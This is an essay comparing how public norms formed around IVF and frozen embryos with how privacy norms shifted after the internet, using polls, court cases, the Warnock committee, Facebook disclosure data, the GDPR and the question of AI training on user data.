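The popular account, that the public hated the idea of IVF until it saw a healthy baby, is disputed. In Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, Ronald Bailey contrasts a 1969 Harris poll, in which a majority of Americans thought test-tube babies were "against God's will", with a Gallup poll taken just after Louise Brown's birth, in which 60% approved. He sees this as the usual course of opinion about new technology and expects people to accept genetically enhanced children in the same way. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against such uses of genetics, replies that this rewrites history, because the public's first reaction in 1978 was "fascination and approval". Both have a stake in the answer, because present objections to "designer babies" count for less if people get used to everything.

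The 1969 poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to have asked about several things together. Weber, in *Test Tube Babies*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, quotes Henig's account of it, in which over half of American adults objected to IVF, donor insemination and surrogacy alike, as contrary to God's will and likely to lead to promiscuity. Promiscuity is an odd thing to fear from a married couple using their own egg and sperm, but a more natural one if the question also covered donors. (Weber says that pollsters repeated "the same poll" in 1978, but the 60% quoted for it is Gallup's figure, from a different question.)

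The term "test-tube baby" was ambiguous. Christianity Today's *Thoughts on Artificial Insemination* (1957) used "test-tube conceptions" for pregnancies from donor sperm, and objected that "we cannot morally agree that it makes no difference whose child this is". Someone who condemned "test-tube babies" in 1969 may have remembered that usage and been objecting to sperm donation rather than IVF.

Some people disliked IVF itself early on. In a 1966 New Zealand newspaper article, *Women Do Not Want Test-Tube Babies*, women in Christchurch said Edwards would be better employed finding ways to control the world's population. But these views came from a reporter's interviews, at a time when nobody could yet perform IVF.

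The best-documented hostility came from specialists. The sociologist Bernard Barber described it in testimony printed in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a volume of papers for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The bioethicist Leon Kass and the theologian Paul Ramsey had criticised Edwards's work in medical journals in the early 1970s, but Barber thought the concern "remained limited to small and knowledgeable elites". Most people probably had no opinion on IVF to change. Even the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal written partly for general readers, had published nothing on human IVF in its first eight years.

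Gallup interviewed a national sample of adults from 4 to 7 August 1978, and 93% had heard of the first birth from in vitro fertilisation. Interviewers explained that a doctor had fertilised a woman's egg with her husband's sperm and placed the embryo in her uterus. They added that some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child they otherwise could not. Asked which view was closer to their own, 60% favoured the operation, 27% opposed it and 13% had no opinion. When asked to suppose that they were married and could not otherwise have the child they wanted, 53% said they would undergo the procedure and 36% said they would not. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003), Gallup's retrospective on the poll, gives the sample as 2,684 and the opposition as 28%.

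Some groups were much less favourable. People with only a grade-school education opposed the operation by 51% to 30%, and non-white respondents were almost evenly divided. Gallup concluded that understanding was the key to approval, since 75% of those who could explain the procedure favoured it, compared with 53% of those who could not. Gallup may be right, but the people who could explain it were also better educated and better off, and the published figures don't separate the effect of understanding from the effects of education and wealth.

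On balance, the polls support the Center for Genetics and Society's reading. No earlier poll included Gallup's question, so we can't rule out that some people changed their minds after seeing a healthy baby but before Gallup interviewed them. But for opinion to have changed as much as the popular story claims, the public must have already considered IVF and rejected it, and there is little evidence that it had.

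### Approval with conditions

A second poll from the same week shows how narrow the approval was. Louis Harris and Associates telephoned 1,501 American women for *Parents* magazine between 4 and 6 August. Of them, 52% approved of the procedure that had led to Louise Brown's birth, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. Yet 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, including many who disapproved or were unsure.

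But only 22% of the same women would have allowed IVF for single women unable to have children, 21% for unmarried couples living together and 11% for "lesbians or homosexuals". Most (63%) also said that doctors should not use the procedure until further testing had shown whether it caused birth defects. When Harris asked about fertilising several eggs and discarding all but one of the embryos, 45% would have allowed it and 40% would not.

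*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 14 national surveys in Australia, each of about 1,000 people, taken between July 1981 and November 2001. Each survey included a question about whether people approved of "the test-tube baby method or IVF program" for married couples who can't have children. Approval was 77% in 1981, soon after Australia's first IVF births. It fell by 8 points the next year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos, and reached 86% in 2001.

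The pollsters added other questions as new uses became controversial.

| Use of the technology | Approval when first asked | Approval when last asked |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertile married couples | 77% (1981) | 86% (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to another couple | 45% (1982) | 65% (1993) |
| Surrogacy using a couple's own embryo | 32% (1982, payment not mentioned) | 53% if unpaid, 30% if commercial (1993) |
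| Donor sperm for single women | 18% (1993) | 38% (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% (1993) | 31% (2000) |

Approval of embryo donation rose by 20 points, while disapproval stayed at 30% and the undecided share fell from 25% to 5%. This looks more like people forming an opinion for the first time than opponents changing their minds, although each survey asked different people and opinions may have shifted in both directions.

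The 1982 question about surrogacy did not distinguish between unpaid and paid arrangements. By 1993, a majority accepted a woman carrying another couple's child as a favour, but 59% disapproved of her doing it for money, a larger share than had disapproved of surrogacy in general in 1982.

Approval of single women and lesbian women using donor sperm rose fastest, though neither use had majority support by 2000. Donor sperm doesn't require IVF, so the rise probably has more to do with changing views of family and homosexuality than with growing familiarity with IVF.

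Japanese respondents made similar distinctions about creating eggs and sperm from stem cells, a technique that clinics do not yet offer. In *Public attitudes in Japan toward the reproductive use of gametes*, 70.8% accepted it for married heterosexual couples whom infertility treatment was unlikely to help, 27.9% for homosexual couples and fewer than 20% for people without a partner. Like Americans in 1978, they seem to have been judging who should become a parent as much as the technique itself.

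Familiarity has not made every use of IVF acceptable, either. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* reports that about two-thirds of Australians disapproved of using IVF to choose an embryo's sex in both 2007 and 2016, and the share who strongly disapproved rose from 31% to 40%. These findings conflict with Bailey's claim that the public has accepted all the practices IVF led to, including sex selection.

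### Objections that a healthy baby could not answer

Before 1978, ethicists wrote most often about the risk that IVF would produce damaged children. LeRoy Walters, who surveyed the literature for the Ethics Advisory Board, ranked this concern ahead of the moral status of the embryo. The births of Louise Brown and the healthy children who followed weakened the objection from risk. When the board held 11 public hearings in the autumn of 1978, with 179 witnesses, the argument it heard most often against federal funding was about the moral status of the embryo, which healthy births could not settle.

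The Catholic Church opposed IVF regardless of its risks. Pius XII condemned attempts at human IVF as immoral in 1956, long before anyone succeeded. The Vatican set out its reasons in *Donum Vitae* (1987). It held that a child should come from the sexual union of its married parents, which rules out IVF even when a couple use their own egg and sperm and no embryo dies. It also held that people should treat an embryo as a person from conception, which rules out discarding any. In Gallup's 1978 poll, however, 56% of Catholics favoured IVF, and half said they would use it.

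Feminists were divided. Shulamith Firestone had argued in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that artificial reproduction could free women from childbearing. By the mid-1980s, an international network called FINRRAGE was campaigning against the new techniques. Its members argued that doctors were experimenting on women, overstating the chances of success and profiting from the pressure on women to become mothers. They had a point about the chances, which Kiefer put at only about one in four even in 2003. Renate Klein, a prominent member of the network, collected women's accounts of infertility treatment in a book that Kovacs and colleagues cite as an example of calls for a ban.

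Feminist critics also tended to treat the techniques as a single development. Nygaard (1992), a Canadian thesis in feminist sociology, examines ten of them together, including IVF, sex selection and contract motherhood. Most poll respondents judged each technique separately. This may be why the critics had little effect on opinion about IVF for married couples, even though much of the public shared their dislike of paid surrogacy.

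### An old wish and a new object

The speed of approval in 1978 shows less than it seems to about how fast people form preferences, because people have always wanted children and IVF gave couples who couldn't conceive another way to have them. When Harris asked women why they approved of IVF, 61% said it helped people who wanted children. In the same survey, 28% had either tried for a year to get pregnant without success or heard from a doctor that they would have trouble, so many knew the problem at first hand.

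If they could not have a baby naturally, 57% would have preferred to adopt and only 21% to use IVF. They already accepted the goal of having a child, so they could compare IVF with adoption without working out any new values.

Stored embryos are different because people had no older wish about them that IVF could extend. Before IVF, nobody had to decide whether to keep, donate or destroy one. Neither "property" nor "person" fits an embryo well. It isn't property in the way a car is, but few people mourn the many embryos that fail to implant in ordinary reproduction.

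Specialists who reasoned from existing beliefs reached opposite conclusions. Kass pointed out that an embryo is alive, that it develops continuously into a child and that IVF doctors create it deliberately. André Hellegers and Richard McCormick, two Catholic scholars, argued that people who are unsure of the value of a human life should give it the benefit of the doubt. Edwards replied that society already accepted intrauterine devices, which he thought almost certainly expelled embryos from the womb. The theologian George Lobo noted that about half of all embryos die in the first two weeks and that some split into twins, and concluded that an embryo this young is not yet a human individual.

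Most Americans accept IVF, but they are divided over destroying the embryos it creates. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82% of American adults called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it morally wrong. Among the 19 practices Gallup asked about, only birth control had wider acceptance. But only 49% called destroying frozen embryos created by IVF acceptable, while 43% called it wrong. In 1978, Harris had found women split 45% to 40% on discarding embryos. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 46 years of experience have made IVF ordinary without bringing people closer to agreement about embryos.

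Some of this division may come from how pollsters ask the question. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) offered a middle option. A quarter of adults favoured making it illegal to destroy embryos created during IVF, about a third opposed such a law, and 4 in 10 neither favoured nor opposed it. Only 8% gave no answer to Gallup's question. Gallup asked about morality and AP-NORC about a law, but it seems likely that many people have no firm view about stored embryos and pick a side only when they have to.

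People may form a view on a reproductive technology when they need one. *A survey of public attitudes towards third-party reproduction in Japan in 2014* found that 37.3% of 2,500 respondents were undecided about whether society should approve the donation of eggs, sperm or embryos, and the same share were undecided about surrogacy. Respondents who had experienced infertility were less often undecided about donation and more often in favour of it.

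### Warnock and the fourteen-day rule

Britain made a rule for embryos without waiting for agreement about them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in July 1984. The committee thought that the question of when life or personhood begins seems factual but also involves moral judgments. It therefore asked how people ought to treat an embryo, much as the drafters of the American law on brain death had agreed on criteria without trying to define death itself.

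The committee concluded that an embryo deserves some protection in law, but less than a child or an adult. It proposed that licensed researchers could study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and that keeping one alive in the laboratory for longer would be a crime. The committee chose this point because the primitive streak, a groove that marks the start of the body's main axis, appears at about day 15. Until about then, an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. The US Ethics Advisory Board had proposed the same limit in 1979, though its reason was that implantation in the womb is normally complete by then.

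Embryos develop gradually, and no biological fact required the committee to set the limit at day 14. Warnock later defended the choice of a number partly because everyone can count to 14, whereas scientists might argue about whether an embryo had reached a certain stage. Under the limit, researchers could work on embryos, and people who feared that one experiment would lead to another had a fixed stopping point backed by criminal law.

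Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and four more objected to creating embryos for that purpose. In 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's private member's bill to ban embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which let clinics and laboratories show that they could keep to Warnock's limits.

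Supporters of research also began to call the embryo before day 14 a "pre-embryo", to distinguish it from the later embryo, from which a single body develops. Critics thought the term was invented to make research sound harmless, and it never became common outside the debate.

In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law later that year. It created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to license clinics and laboratories. It made the 14-day limit law and required consent from the people whose eggs and sperm had produced an embryo before anyone could store or use it. The Act also made the woman who carries a child its legal mother, even if another woman provided the egg.

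That rule settles who the legal mother is at birth, but it complicates surrogacy. The surrogate is the legal mother even when the child is genetically another couple's, so the couple must ask a court to transfer parenthood. Britain had banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, after a public outcry over a woman paid to carry a baby for a couple abroad, and British courts still will not enforce a surrogacy agreement. Laws elsewhere vary widely. California courts enforce paid contracts, while Italy in 2024 made it a crime for its citizens to use a surrogate even in another country.

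Britain took 12 years after Louise Brown's birth to pass a comprehensive law. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory then spread to about a dozen other countries, in law or in guidelines, and scientists kept to it. But for most of that time the limit did not restrict their work, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week.

In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited experiments and called for public discussion of whether to allow it. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's regulator backed the same limit in late 2024. The British limit remains 14 days, and only Parliament can change it.

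Supporters of an extension argue that the third and fourth weeks matter most for understanding miscarriage and birth defects, and that after 28 days researchers can study tissue from terminated pregnancies instead. Opponents reply that a limit is worth little if legislators move it as soon as it gets in scientists' way. Supporters appeal to the value of the research and don't offer a new account of the embryo to replace the one about twins and the primitive streak, so a 28-day rule would rest on different grounds from the old one. Meanwhile, scientists have begun to grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, without egg or sperm, and lawyers disagree about whether the word "embryo" in the Act covers them.

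### The United States: a common practice with no common rule

American governments never made a comparable bargain. The federal ban on new IVF research grants began in August 1975, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board concluded that IVF research was ethically acceptable. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board Panel Tests Test Tube Baby* explained that this meant the research was defensible but still controversial. Time expected the ban to end soon, but HEW never acted on the board's advice. The board closed in 1980, and since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos.

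Private clinics went ahead without federal money, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981. Some witnesses had warned the board that this would happen, and according to the board's report to HEW, they wanted federal funding partly because it would bring regulations. Weber draws the same lesson from Henig's history, that the longer a debate continues without legislation or public money, the less control society has over the technology. Americans got wide access to IVF and left the status of embryos to the courts.

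In 1973 a department head at Columbia University stopped an attempt at IVF by destroying the culture that held a couple's eggs and sperm. The couple, the Del Zios, sued, and in 1978 a jury awarded them $50,000 for emotional distress. The board's legal advisers thought courts were unlikely to go further and treat the destruction of an embryo as the "wrongful death" of a child. In 1992 the Tennessee Supreme Court, deciding a divorced couple's dispute over frozen embryos, held that the embryos fell into a category between persons and property and deserved special respect.

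In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor applied to embryos outside the womb, an outcome the advisers had thought unlikely. The parents had sued under that law after a hospital patient wandered into a clinic's storage area and dropped several frozen embryos. Cromer notes in *Embryo Personhood’s IVF Problem* that the court relied on a 2018 amendment to the state constitution recognising the "sanctity of unborn life". Clinics stopped treating patients for fear of being sued. Within weeks, legislators of both parties passed a law protecting IVF providers from civil and criminal liability. They left the constitutional wording as it was, so an embryo can still count as a child in Alabama.

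Many voters share this contradiction. In a 2024 survey by the research group PRRI that Cromer analyses, 85% of Americans opposed making IVF illegal, and 39% supported laws declaring that human life begins at fertilisation. Majorities of white evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Protestants and Latter-day Saints took both positions. A person can hold both without noticing that they conflict until a court applies the second to frozen embryos. The Southern Baptist Convention saw the conflict and voted in June 2024 to oppose IVF because it destroys embryos. Rodney Miller, an anti-abortion Christian who built a family by adopting embryos, drew the opposite conclusion from the Alabama case and told reporters that "fewer children will be born because of this".

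National politicians have since focused on access to IVF, which voters agree about. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans each introduced Senate bills to protect it, but neither party's bills passed. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to find ways of making IVF cheaper, and in October he announced discounts on fertility drugs and guidance to help employers offer fertility benefits. None of these measures defines what an embryo is or sets rules for what clinics may do with unused embryos.

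## Privacy after the internet: norms that moved without settling

When the internet arrived, people already had rules for almost every kind of personal information, whereas in 1978 nobody had a rule for frozen embryos. Patients knew what a doctor could repeat, and friends knew which secrets to keep. The internet caused trouble by carrying information out of the settings where those rules applied. Some of the rules held and others changed, but there is still much information for which no rule is known and accepted by most people.

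### The camera and the bag of flour

People had to rethink privacy before the internet, too. In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a camera simple enough for amateurs. By 1905 his company had sold 1.2 million of them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. Newspapers paid twice as much for pictures taken of famous people without their knowledge as for authorized studio portraits.

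In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that the law needed to respond to "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise". Libel law covered only damage to reputation, and a picture can humiliate someone without harming their reputation. But judges had long barred people from publishing others' private letters. In one English case they had even forbidden a printed description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure.

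Warren and Brandeis made a new legal concept by redescribing old cases. They concluded that judges who said they were protecting property had really been enforcing a more general right "to be let alone". If a man notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife, the law protects the fact rather than the prose. Because that fact has no market value, they thought the judges could not have been protecting property.

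Warren and Brandeis also thought that the more gossip newspapers printed, the lower "social standards" sank and the more gossip readers wanted. If they were right, a practice that offends people at first can weaken the norm against it.

The courts were slow to accept the new right. Abigail Roberson, a 17-year-old from Rochester, New York, discovered that a flour company had put her portrait on 25,000 copies of an advertisement without asking. She sued for $15,000, and in 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her. Chief Judge Alton Parker wrote that others might take such a picture as a compliment to their beauty. *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights* (Gandhi, 2026) describes the public anger that followed. In 1903 the state legislature made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for trade without written consent. Georgia's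 supreme court recognised a right to privacy in 1905, and nearly every other state court eventually did the same.

New York's law came 15 years after the first Kodak and is still in force. But it covered only commercial use, so photographers could still take pictures of strangers. When Parker complained about photographers during his 1904 presidential campaign, Roberson reminded him in an open letter that he had "no such right".

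### Contextual integrity

Photographers and their defenders could argue that anything visible in public was open to all. Companies later made the same argument about data. By that argument, a data broker may record what is in your trolley because other shoppers can see it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum answered in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that information is subject to the norms of the setting in which people share it, even when that setting is public.

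Nissenbaum explains the theory more fully in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy, so a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context, such as health care, friendship or employment. To check this, one has to specify five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared, such as "in confidence" or "with the subject's consent". Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle.

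Suppose a woman posts a party photograph of herself for her friends to see. One of them shows it to the woman's employer. Later, the company that runs the site uses the photograph to train an AI model.

| | Friends see it | Her employer sees it | The company trains a model on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | A friend | The woman |
| Recipient | Her friends | Her employer | The company, which already stored it |
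| Type of information | A picture of an evening out | Evidence about an employee's conduct | Image data |
| Transmission principle | For friends only | Without her knowledge | Under terms she accepted on joining |

The old norm should probably stand when the employer sees the pictures. The sender, the recipient and the condition have all changed, so the flow breaks a norm of friendship. For Nissenbaum, this creates a presumption against the flow, but she then weighs the interests of those affected, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the context. The employer has some interest in knowing how staff behave. But if friends' pictures regularly reached employers, people would stop sharing them, and friendship would suffer.

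Training a model on the photograph is a harder case. The company already had the photograph, so hardly anything in the table changes except how the company treats the image. The main change is in the use, which is not among the five parameters. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add it, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". There may also be no old norm to favour, because few people who posted photographs a decade ago had any expectation about training. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no sensible precursor and thinks that evaluators can still weigh interests, values and purposes directly. Weighing these may show whether the training is acceptable, but it can't show what people expect, because they may not expect anything yet.

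One objection to the theory is that entrenched norms often favor the powerful. Nissenbaum accepts that they may, and hopes that weighing the norms will show when they do. Another difficulty is that the theory starts from existing norms, which a company that controls how information flows may be able to change.

### What 5,076 Facebook users did

The best long-term evidence on this comes from Facebook's early years. In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed 5,076 profiles in the Carnegie Mellon University network from 2005 to 2011. Once a year they recorded what was visible to a network member who had no Facebook friends, which they called "public" disclosure. They tracked 12 items present on profiles throughout the period.

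Sharing with strangers fell every year until 2009. In 2005, 86.2% of the panel showed their date of birth to the whole network, and by October 2009, 22.4% did. Sharing of some items then rose again, while sharing of others kept falling or barely changed.

| Share of the panel showing the item publicly | Nov 2005 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 86.0% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
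| Hometown | 78.5% | 13.6% | 33.3% | 40.8% |
| Favourite music | 66.9% | 13.5% | 36.8% | 36.2% |
| Favourite films | 65.6% | 13.1% | 25.7% | 26.4% |
| Date of birth | 86.2% | 22.4% | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Political affiliation | 60.4% | 13.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Phone number | 33.6% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.6% |

Stutzman and colleagues trace the reversal to two changes Facebook made between the 2009 and 2010 snapshots. In December 2009 it introduced a new privacy interface, which treated some information as public whatever the user had chosen before. In April 2010 it began turning entries such as hometown, school and favourite music into links to public pages. Users saw a screen with the options "Link All" and "Ask Me Later" and, in smaller type, an option to choose pages one by one, but no button for refusing.

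This explanation is convincing because the entries that became more public were the ones Facebook had converted into links. Users revealed their hometown and favourite films but continued to hide their birthday and politics, a difference that a more relaxed attitude to privacy would not easily explain. By May 2011 most of the converted entries had not returned to their 2009 levels.

While users hid more from strangers, they probably shared more with their friends, and therefore with Facebook. Stutzman and colleagues inferred this from other evidence rather than measuring it in the panel. The number of profile fields more than tripled between 2005 and 2012. Status updates encouraged people to add something every day, and friends could tag them in photographs. Facebook reported in 2011 that the amount an average user shared was doubling each year. Apps also collected data. Stutzman and colleagues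 cite a study that counted 138 million requests by popular apps for permission to see users' birthdays, which the panel had mostly hidden from strangers. They call Facebook, app makers and, indirectly, advertisers "silent listeners".

They suggest that detailed privacy settings may even have encouraged this, because controlling which other users can see a post may give people a sense of control and draw their attention away from the company itself. They do not claim to have proved this for Facebook, but it fits laboratory experiments on disclosure.

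The panel was not typical of Facebook's users. Most members were Carnegie Mellon undergraduates who had joined early, and about 61% were men. Stutzman and colleagues could not tell whether someone had hidden an item or deleted it. Surveys and a study of New York users found a similar move away from public sharing, so the decline was probably not limited to Carnegie Mellon. The evidence for the reversal is narrower, but the changes to the interface applied well beyond one university.

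### The norm that Zuckerberg described

On 8 January 2010, a month after the new interface appeared, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at an awards ceremony in San Francisco. Prince's *Facebook CEO* (2010) reported that he had called privacy less of a "social norm". Other headlines claimed he had declared privacy dead. Laboratorium's *Things Mark Zuckerberg Has Not Said* (2010) checked the recording and found that he had said neither.

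Zuckerberg said that people had become comfortable sharing more information, and more kinds of it, "more openly and with more people", and that this social norm had "evolved over time". He saw Facebook's role as continually updating its system to reflect current norms.

The panel supports only part of Zuckerberg's claim. People were probably sharing more, and more kinds of information, with their friends. But the early users in the panel had become less open with strangers four years in a row. Facebook had about 350 million users by then, and newer ones may have felt differently, but Zuckerberg offered no evidence that they did. Laboratorium pointed out that he also failed to distinguish changes in norms that came from outside Facebook from changes that Facebook had helped cause.

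Privacy groups complained about Facebook to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2009. In November 2011 the FTC announced a settlement of charges that Facebook had deceived its users. Among other things, the FTC alleged that the company had made friend lists public without warning people who had set them to private. Facebook agreed to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to have outside auditors check its practices for 20 years. Because the FTC charged Facebook with breaking its own promises, it did not have to decide what the norm for friend lists should be.

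A default is the setting that applies when a user does nothing. Because most people leave many settings alone, whoever chooses the default largely determines what people appear to accept. Someone who measured public sharing only in 2009 and 2010 might have concluded that Zuckerberg was right.

### Why conduct is poor evidence of a norm

Researchers have long noticed that people say they care about privacy but give away personal information for very little. This is called the privacy paradox. One explanation is that people don't care much and exaggerate their concern in polls. Marketers have favoured the explanation that people knowingly trade their data for discounts and free services.

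Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) surveyed Americans and rejected the marketers' account. They concluded that many people believed companies would collect their data whatever they did, and were resigned to it. Fortune (2015) reported this alongside a Pew survey of nearly 500 adults, very few of whom felt they had "a lot of control" over how others collected and used information about them. Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, later defined digital resignation as the condition of people who want control over what companies know about them but feel unable to get it. They consider it rational and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, add that institutions as well as individuals can come to accept data collection as inevitable.

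Other explanations concern what people can know. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies cannot fix a system that expects people to understand every relevant fact when they agree. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can decide sensibly when they are uncertain how a company will use their data and what harm might follow. On that view, clicking "accept" reveals almost nothing about what a person values.

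*From Framework to Practice* (2026), a survey of young people who use voice assistants, found that they knew where the privacy settings were but were less confident that they could prevent unwanted recording. They were also more likely to avoid a feature altogether than to review permissions or delete recordings. A company could see from its usage figures that they avoided a feature, but not why.

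These explanations can all be true of the same person at different times. *From Neglect to Resignation* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and again in 2017, 2020 and 2023, when 25 remained. At first, the users thought apps requested their contacts or location because they needed them to work. Later, they noticed tracking when advertisements matched their searches and conversations, and some kept separate accounts or gave the apps misleading signals. By the end, many believed that companies could infer so much from traces of ordinary activity that such tactics were hardly worth the effort.

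The users also came to see a permission that had seemed harmless in 2014 as the start of a profile. They had consented to it, but with a different understanding of what it meant. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, so the study cannot show how common this change is. It does show that people can leave a permission switched on out of indifference in one year and resignation in another.

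A social norm rests on what people expect of one another, but resigned users go along with data collection because refusing seems pointless, so their compliance does not establish that a norm exists. Some may eventually stop minding, which philosophers would call an adaptive preference, but continued use of a service cannot show whether they have.

Low concern about privacy is part of why people share their data, but not the main reason. People do enjoy what they get in return, and some would probably share just as much if they fully understood the exchange. Yet Facebook's users spent four years hiding information from strangers, and they did so when they could see who was looking and had a setting that worked.

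### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

Governments started working on data privacy well before most people had encountered the problem. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of fair practice for computerised records, and several European countries passed data protection laws in the 1970s. The committee and the lawmakers were thinking of government and company databases.

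In 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that required every member state to have a data protection law. Organisations could collect personal data only for a stated purpose and needed a legal ground, such as consent, to use it. People could see and correct their records, and independent regulators would supervise compliance. Few European households were online then. This reversed the usual order, because an authoritative rule was in place before most people had faced a hard case.

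But each country applied the directive in its own way, and the penalties were often too small to worry a large company. The European Commission proposed a replacement in 2012. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies directly in every member state, and the most serious breaches can bring fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

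The GDPR also restricts defaults. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A service must not make someone's personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless that person acts to allow it. Facebook's December 2009 change would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

New York's legislators followed an existing norm in 1903, since the public was already angry about Roberson's portrait. The GDPR partly followed norms and partly created them. Its rule on defaults matches what the Carnegie Mellon users had been trying to do for themselves, but there was no widespread custom of asking a company for a copy of one's data or telling it to erase a record. Specialists had developed most of these ideas, and the law turned them into duties that companies had to learn.

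Companies did learn them, and other governments passed similar laws. China's took effect in 2021, and India passed one in 2023. Regulators and companies now argue mostly about how to apply the rules. In 2022 the French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors, took more clicks than accepting them. In 2025 it fined Google another €325 million, partly for setting advertising cookies without valid consent when people created an account. One would expect such disputes once a norm has settled, and companies and regulators do seem to agree on the need for some legal ground.

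It is less clear whether the law has created a norm for everyone else. Most people see only a banner asking for consent, which many click to get rid of. Nissenbaum's criticism applies here, because a rule that allows almost any flow of information with the person's agreement sets out how to agree, but not which flows are appropriate. Meng and colleagues recorded the resignation of users in China in 2023, two years after that country's law took effect. The law had not restored those users' sense of control, though the study can't show how they would have felt without it.

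### Training data and chatbot conversations

AI developers have raised the question again by training models on old posts, a use that few of the people who wrote them had in mind. Under the GDPR, a developer can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this could cover training AI models, depending on the case. Regulators must consider, among other things, whether people could reasonably have expected the use.

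That makes the law depend partly on a norm that has not formed. It also favors companies, because the more widely they announce and carry out the practice, the more reasonable it becomes for people to expect it. In May 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, began training models on the public posts of adult users in the EU unless they objected. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta, and the court refused. That November the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI training.

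Conversations with chatbots are more personal than most posts, and defaults matter for them too. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, changed its consumer terms so that it could train on people's conversations unless they opted out. Before then, it generally had not trained on them without permission.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, June 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Nearly all had some concern about privacy, but knowing the company's policy on training predicted who took steps to protect themselves, while concern did not. This counts against the idea that people fail to act because they don't care. However, some people may have learned the policy by taking those steps, since someone who opens the settings to turn training off will see it there.

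Zou also asked each person to choose between pairs of imaginary subscription plans. The plans differed in price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou used these choices to estimate what each feature was worth to users. They would pay most, about $11.20 a month, to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, and more when the task was sensitive. The exact figure deserves some caution because nobody had to pay real money and Zou works for a company, Profound, rather than a university.

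The old norm against strangers reading private letters extends easily to an employee reading a chat, but people have no comparable norm about training a model on one. IVF patients similarly had no earlier wishes about frozen embryos.

### Which flows have a settled norm

Privacy as a whole has no settled norm, and the theory of contextual integrity suggests it never had one. Different norms govern different flows of information, and some are much more settled than others.

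| Flow of information | State of the norm | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor tells an advertiser about a patient's illness | Settled against it | A professional duty of secrecy centuries older than the internet |
| A company puts someone's face in an advertisement without asking | Settled against it in the United States | New York's law of 1903 and later rulings in nearly every state |
| A site shows strangers what a user meant for friends | Largely settled against it | Users' own choices from 2005 to 2009, the FTC settlement and the GDPR's rule on defaults |
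| A company tracks people and infers things about them | Not settled | Rules that companies know, alongside users who feel resigned |
| Staff at an AI company read users' conversations | Perhaps forming against it | Zou's choice experiment |
| A developer trains a model on posts or conversations | Not settled | Changing company terms, and laws that depend on what people expect |

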